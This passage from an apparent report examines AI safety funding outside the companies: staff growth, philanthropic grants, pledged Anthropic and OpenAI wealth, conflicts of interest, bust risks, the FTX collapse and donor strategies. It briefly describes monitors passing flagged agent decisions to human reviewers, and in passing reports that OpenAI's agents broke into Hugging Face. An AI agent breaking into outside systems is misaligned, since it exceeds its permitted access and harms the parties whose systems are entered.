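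People may remain the bottleneck even if agents do most of the research. Business Today reports that Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. That number is manageable if the monitors select the right cases and the reviewers judge them well. Earlier in the year, some reviewers dismissed automatic warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use too long. More computing power would have produced more warnings without giving those reviewers more time to judge them.

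## Safety funding outside the companies, in boom and in bust

Safety researchers at non-profits, universities and government institutes have to find someone to fund them, and a growing share of that money depends on what AI companies are worth. Unlike safety teams inside the companies, they don't compete with product teams for chips or a chief executive's attention.

### How many people, and how much money

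About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst estimated 400 for 2022. Both totals include safety teams at companies such as Google DeepMind, so the number working outside the companies is smaller.

A rise in staff from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40 per cent a year. That rate is probably too high, because the newer list includes organisations that the older one missed. Trends fitted to the newer list alone give 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for everyone else. These rates are probably too low, because the analyst assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. For example, Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are counted from 2010, when the company began.

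The staff numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and publications. One reader noticed that revisions kept raising the earlier figures and suggested the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

This uncertainty is too small to hide an absolute decline, so the number of people in safety work grew during the boom. Safety work's share of the AI field may well have fallen. Another reader guessed that the rest of the field was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, partly because OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. But that range overlaps with the growth estimates for safety work, and many of OpenAI's employees don't do research.

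Grants have grown much faster than staff. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. Four of the entries are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Total | $490m | $1,700m |

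Some grants may be counted twice, because these funders also give through one another. Coefficient's forecast also looks high. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it would give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of that is for global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. If AI safety received the other half, Coefficient would have nothing left for farm animals or its other causes. The forecast could still be right if it includes grants that Coefficient promises in 2026 and pays later.

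Even a much smaller increase would continue a steep rise. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* quotes an estimate that the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Reaching $400 million two years later would be a nearly ninefold increase, although the later figure may cover more kinds of work.

If the four funders gave $1.7 billion in 2026 and the field grew by 40 per cent, to 1,540 people, grants per person would rise from about $450,000 to $1.1 million. Some of the extra money would pay for computing power, but much of the rest would probably go on higher pay, as in Romer's argument about scientists.

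People who can choose good grants are also scarce. In late 2025 Coefficient had three grant investigators for technical safety research. It had tripled that team within a year, and its technical grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. Coefficient says the quality of its grants did not drop, so good projects had apparently gone unfunded because too few people were available to review applications. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, and the bulletin lists two people there who work on those grants.

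### Promised money and spendable money

Coefficient has given away more than $8 billion since 2014, mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It supported AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so some independent safety work would be funded even without the boom. But Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. The couple moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson said in an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Berger says Coefficient wants to spend faster partly because so much AI wealth is coming. The boom can therefore increase grants before any of the wealth it creates is donated.

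The sums on their way are enormous:

| Source | Approximate value | When it can reach charities | Who chooses the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112bn | No deadline, not binding | Each founder |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares | $23bn | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each employee |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $53bn | When employees give theirs | Follows the employee's gift |
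| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80bn | When Anthropic decides | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130bn | When the foundation decides | The foundation |

The total is nearly $400 billion, about 800 times what the four funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Most of it is pledged shares, so its value depends on the share price. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. Those pledges have since tripled in value, although no more shares have been pledged.

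The employee and matching figures come from a TechCrunch estimate reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate, and one for each share that newer staff donate. It has set aside more than 550 million shares for the matching. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their holdings until the spring, and some will put them into donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get a tax deduction immediately, but the money can stay there for years before a charity receives it.

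Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October and gave it 5 per cent of the company's shares. The fund can receive another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half, if the board agrees, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright. A private foundation in America has to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year and publish its tax returns. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* quotes Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, on the difference. Anthropic keeps control of the fund's decisions and chooses how much to disclose. At a foundation's minimum rate, the fund would give away $4 billion a year, but it is not required to.

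That fund may spend little on safety. Its first commitment is $200 million to study and address AI's effects on workers. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company, while the fund makes other kinds of giving possible.

The OpenAI Foundation has similarly broad interests. It holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025 and about $220 billion at investors' spring 2026 valuation. Its first grants under the People-First AI Fund, $40.5 million in December 2025, went to 208 American community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year on jobs, curing diseases, "AI resilience" and other programmes. Resilience means reducing AI's risks so that society can make the most of its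 benefits. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *AI 時代のレジリエンス*, the Japanese version of the foundation's announcement, that it was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants. That is a substantial sum for work close to safety, but it is about a thousandth of the value of the foundation's stake.

Individual donors will also spread their money across many causes. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and supports work on malaria and animal welfare as well as AI. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes wild animal charities preparing for a windfall.

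Even on modest assumptions, AI safety would still get a lot of money. The founders' pledges, the employees' shares and the matching come to $188 billion. Suppose half of that eventually reaches charity, donors spend a tenth of it each year, and a tenth of the spending goes to AI safety. Safety work would then get about $940 million a year, nearly twice what the four funders gave in 2025. If Anthropic's shares then fell by half, the annual amount would be $470 million.

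### What the boom draws away

More safety funding doesn't help much if the people it would pay have gone to work for AI developers. About 70 per cent of people who earned AI doctorates in America in 2020 went into industry, compared with about 20 per cent in 2004. Most of that shift came before the present boom, and the figures cover all AI researchers, so they are weak evidence of how many safety researchers have moved to industry because of the boom.

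The evidence for safety in particular is mostly individual cases. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its safety policy. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes in America, Britain and elsewhere have struggled to keep staff. When a researcher moves from a government institute to a developer's safety team, the total number of safety researchers stays the same, but there is one fewer who can check that developer without being on its payroll.

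The gap between outsiders and developers is clearer in computing power. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models that may not be trustworthy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 18 hours. If safety work used 3 per cent of that computing, the rough figure from the previous section, Anthropic's safety teams used about $270 million worth in six months. Coefficient's grants to the entire field averaged $200 million per half-year in 2025.

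Independent researchers can do a lot with small models and models that anyone can download, but they usually need a developer's permission to study the newest ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises because the records were there. But the newest models would not exist without the boom, so although the gap in computing power is good evidence of relative crowding out, it is weak evidence of counterfactual crowding out.

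### Public money

Governments could pay for independent safety work without relying on AI wealth, but their early budgets were small. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for a similar institute in 2024, less than a third of a single grant from Coefficient to Redwood.

Berger thinks philanthropy is a natural way to fund this work until governments are ready to regulate, and expects that regulators could later hire the people trained with this funding. A government institute has legal authority that a charity lacks. Its budget doesn't fall automatically with Anthropic's share price, though it can fall after an election, and public pay scales make it hard to match the salaries developers offer.

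Ten older foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, have also promised $500 million over five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). The money, an average of $100 million a year, is for democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, so only part of it would count as safety work here.

### Paying the people who check

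Many future donors to AI safety own shares in the companies that safety researchers scrutinise. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, told Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse", criticising companies that define their own charitable purpose. People make the same complaint about donations from those companies' employees, because an evaluator who hopes for a grant from Anthropic's staff has a reason to judge Anthropic leniently.

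Bias is more likely to affect which projects get money than what an evaluator writes in a report. Donors who work at Anthropic probably think that careful companies should build powerful AI, so they may readily fund technical research and evaluations but give almost nothing to campaigns to stop AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could also have thought the group ineffective, and outsiders can't tell the reason from a rejection. Wolfolds warns that non-profits tend to shift their programmes towards work that attracts funding, so the bias can spread without anyone asking for it.

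The concentration of funding makes this worse. In early 2025 more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and many organisations relied on it for about 80 per cent of their budgets. Coefficient itself has asked for more funders who will make different funding decisions. Thousands of Anthropic employees could become those funders if they don't all give their money to the same few advisers.

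Berger replies to the objection that the alternatives are worse. He says that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy, that governments move slowly, and that nobody should want companies to regulate themselves. He also says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In the Hugging Face case, Redwood was examining OpenAI while funded by money that came mostly from Facebook. If Coefficient's links to Anthropic had biased Redwood, they would more plausibly have made it too harsh on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, than too kind.

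Rules about donations can remove the most direct conflicts of interest. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with on major risk decisions, and that it has been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large developers. Several other safety groups had published no policy on donations from developers' staff. An evaluator can easily follow a strict rule while it has plenty of other donors, but this becomes much harder when they disappear.

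A funder can refuse a donation more easily than it can avoid owning AI shares. The Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network bought shares in Anthropic, and wrote in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024) that they wanted both a financial return and a benefit to society. Even the older foundations therefore have a stake in a developer's success, though it is presumably small compared with their other assets.

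The objection justifies disclosure and more varied funders, but not refusing the money altogether. An evaluator with a possible bias can still find a dangerous fault, and other researchers can check the work, but only if someone funds the evaluation.

### What a bust would take away

TNW argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI valuations, so it will shrink just when the need for scrutiny grows. The prediction about funding is convincing, because a crash in AI shares would probably come when other shares were falling too, and donors who feel poorer give less. Whether the need would grow depends on why the shares fell.

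If shares fell because AI progress had slowed, safety researchers would have more time to study each generation of models. In the earlier worked example, 714 researchers with six months per generation could do 357 researcher-years of work on it. If a bust left only 500 researchers but gave them a full year, they could do 500 researcher-years. If shares fell because competition had destroyed profits, progress might continue, and developers short of cash would be tempted to skip tests.

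Lower pay for researchers would offset part of the lost funding. If pay in the same example fell from $420,000 back to $300,000, the safety budget could shrink by 29 per cent, from $300 million to $214 million, before anyone had to leave. But donors can cancel next year's grants faster than pay usually falls.

Computing power should get cheaper faster. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would let newcomers challenge the large technology companies. AI chips lose their value within a few years, whereas the cables left over from the dot-com boom lasted for decades. But safety researchers don't need to compete with those companies, and old chips are good enough for many experiments on how models work, provided researchers can buy them before they wear out.

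A bust would also change whom politicians listen to. People who had warned about powerful AI could look as if they had fallen for the hype, and laws against catastrophic risk might seem unnecessary. This would be unfair if the shares had fallen for unrelated reasons, but voters and journalists may not make the distinction. Some campaigners instead expect a bust to make regulation easier, because AI companies would have less money for lobbying and less political influence. Artists, workers and people who dislike data centres might then join safety groups in support of new rules.

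Those rules would probably deal with copyright, jobs and electricity bills before catastrophic risks. A government may also prefer rescuing a large failing industry to regulating it. Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, expects America's central bank to support the financial system after a crash and thinks this could make politics more polarised. It is hard to predict whether that polarisation would make a careful AI law easier to pass.

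### The collapse of FTX

AI safety has already suddenly lost a major funder. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched a charitable fund called the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, for causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention.

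FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that they could not honour many of the grants they had promised. FTX's administrators then tried to recover money that charities had already received, and sought information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the same area while it reconsidered its standards. People who had left good jobs to start safety organisations now had to compete for less money with many more applicants.

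The damage didn't last long enough to show up in the staff counts, which rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. But the timing was lucky, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and public interest in AI soared while the field was short of money. After an AI bust, public interest and funding would probably fall together.

In other respects, FTX is too gloomy a precedent. Bankman-Fried had stolen from his customers, so the administrators could ask charities for refunds. Jeff Kaufman, a donor who works on detecting pandemics, told Transformer that nobody could claw back donations of Anthropic shares just because the shares later fell. Anthropic also has real revenue, and thousands of people will give its shares away, each on their own schedule. Having many donors protects charities from one person's crimes or change of heart, but not from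 a crash in Anthropic's share price, because all the donors hold shares in the same company.

A fall in funding would also do more damage now. If the four funders' grants reach $1.7 billion in 2026, returning to the 2025 level would mean a 71 per cent cut. Organisations that had stayed at their 2025 size could survive that, but it would be disastrous for those that had hired on the basis of 2026 funding.

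### The autumn sell-off

The autumn sell-off reduced the promised money before it could have much effect on grants. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, which would have made the shares in its Public Benefit Fund worth $100 billion. At the listing price they were worth about $75 billion. The price has risen since, and the sell-off may not explain the whole shortfall. Because most employees can't yet give away their shares, a lower price mainly reduces what charities can expect next year.

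Charities seem to have been cautious about the expected windfall. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared for a surge in donations without counting on one.

### How donors can smooth their spending

A donor can keep a reserve in cash or government bonds, so that a crash doesn't force her to cut grants at once. She can also base her giving on the fund's average value over several years. Suppose a fund is worth $4 billion, $8 billion and $12 billion in successive years, then falls to $6 billion. If it gives 5 per cent of its current value, its grants drop from $600 million to $300 million in the year of the crash. If it gives 5 per cent of its average value over three years, they rise from $400 million to $433 million.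 The averaging rule holds back money during the boom, when researchers are expensive, and spends it when they are cheaper. But the grants in the crash year use up 7 per cent of the remaining fund, so the fund would be in trouble if prices stayed low.

Selling shares early gives donors more certainty but can mean giving up very large gains. Anthropic let employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anyone who sold then gave up most of the rise to $1.5 trillion. FTX's administrators sold its large stake in Anthropic in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, a small fraction of what it would have been worth at the listing. Most donors would do better to sell in stages. Someone with $10 million of shares who sells half has $6 million if the price then falls by 80 per cent, compared with $2 million if she had sold nothing. If the price triples,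 she has $20 million instead of $30 million.

Some donors keep AI shares so that they will have more money in the futures where it is most useful, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows and AI shares probably rise, so the donor has more to spend on safety. If AI stalls, the donor loses money but also has less need for it.

Suppose a donor has $100 million, and AI shares are equally likely to rise or fall by 80 per cent, so their expected return is zero. Each million dollars spent on safety work does 3 units of good if AI is advancing fast and 1 unit if it isn't.

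| What happens | Value of the AI shares | Good done if she held cash | Good done if she held shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares rise, AI advances fast | $180m | 300 | 540 |
| Shares crash, AI slows | $20m | 100 | 20 |
| Shares crash, AI still advances fast | $20m | 300 | 60 |

If shares crash only when AI slows, holding them does 280 units of good on average, compared with 200 for cash. If half of the crashes happen while AI keeps advancing, the averages are 290 for shares and 250 for cash. The hedge is still better on average, but its advantage halves, and in the last row she does only a fifth as much good as she would have with cash. The autumn sell-off looked more like that row than the one above it, since Nvidia lost almost half its value without any sign that AI progress had stopped. The example also assumes that the last million dollars does as much good as the first. It usually does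 less, which favours holding both shares and cash.

Mission hedging also makes the conflict of interest worse. A donor whose future giving depends on AI shares has a reason to oppose a pause in AI development, even if a pause would do more good than her donations. Putting the shares in a charitable fund would prevent her from profiting personally, but she would still want more to give.

Donors choose when to give separately from which assets to hold. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* assumes that money stops mattering once AI transforms the world, so a donor should give an equal amount each year until then. If she knew this would take ten years, she would give a tenth of her fund each year. But she doesn't know how long it will take. At that rate, she would still have half her money if the change came in five years, and she would run out ten years too soon if it took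 twenty.

Donors who expect the Anthropic money to arrive have another reason to give now. Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that a dollar given in the next few months would probably do much more good than one given in a few years, when wealthier donors would have funded the best projects. He accepted that Anthropic could fail or that its staff could prefer other causes. A small donor who follows his advice loses little if he is wrong, but if every donor followed it, charities would hire for a boom in donations and have no reserves if the boom never came.
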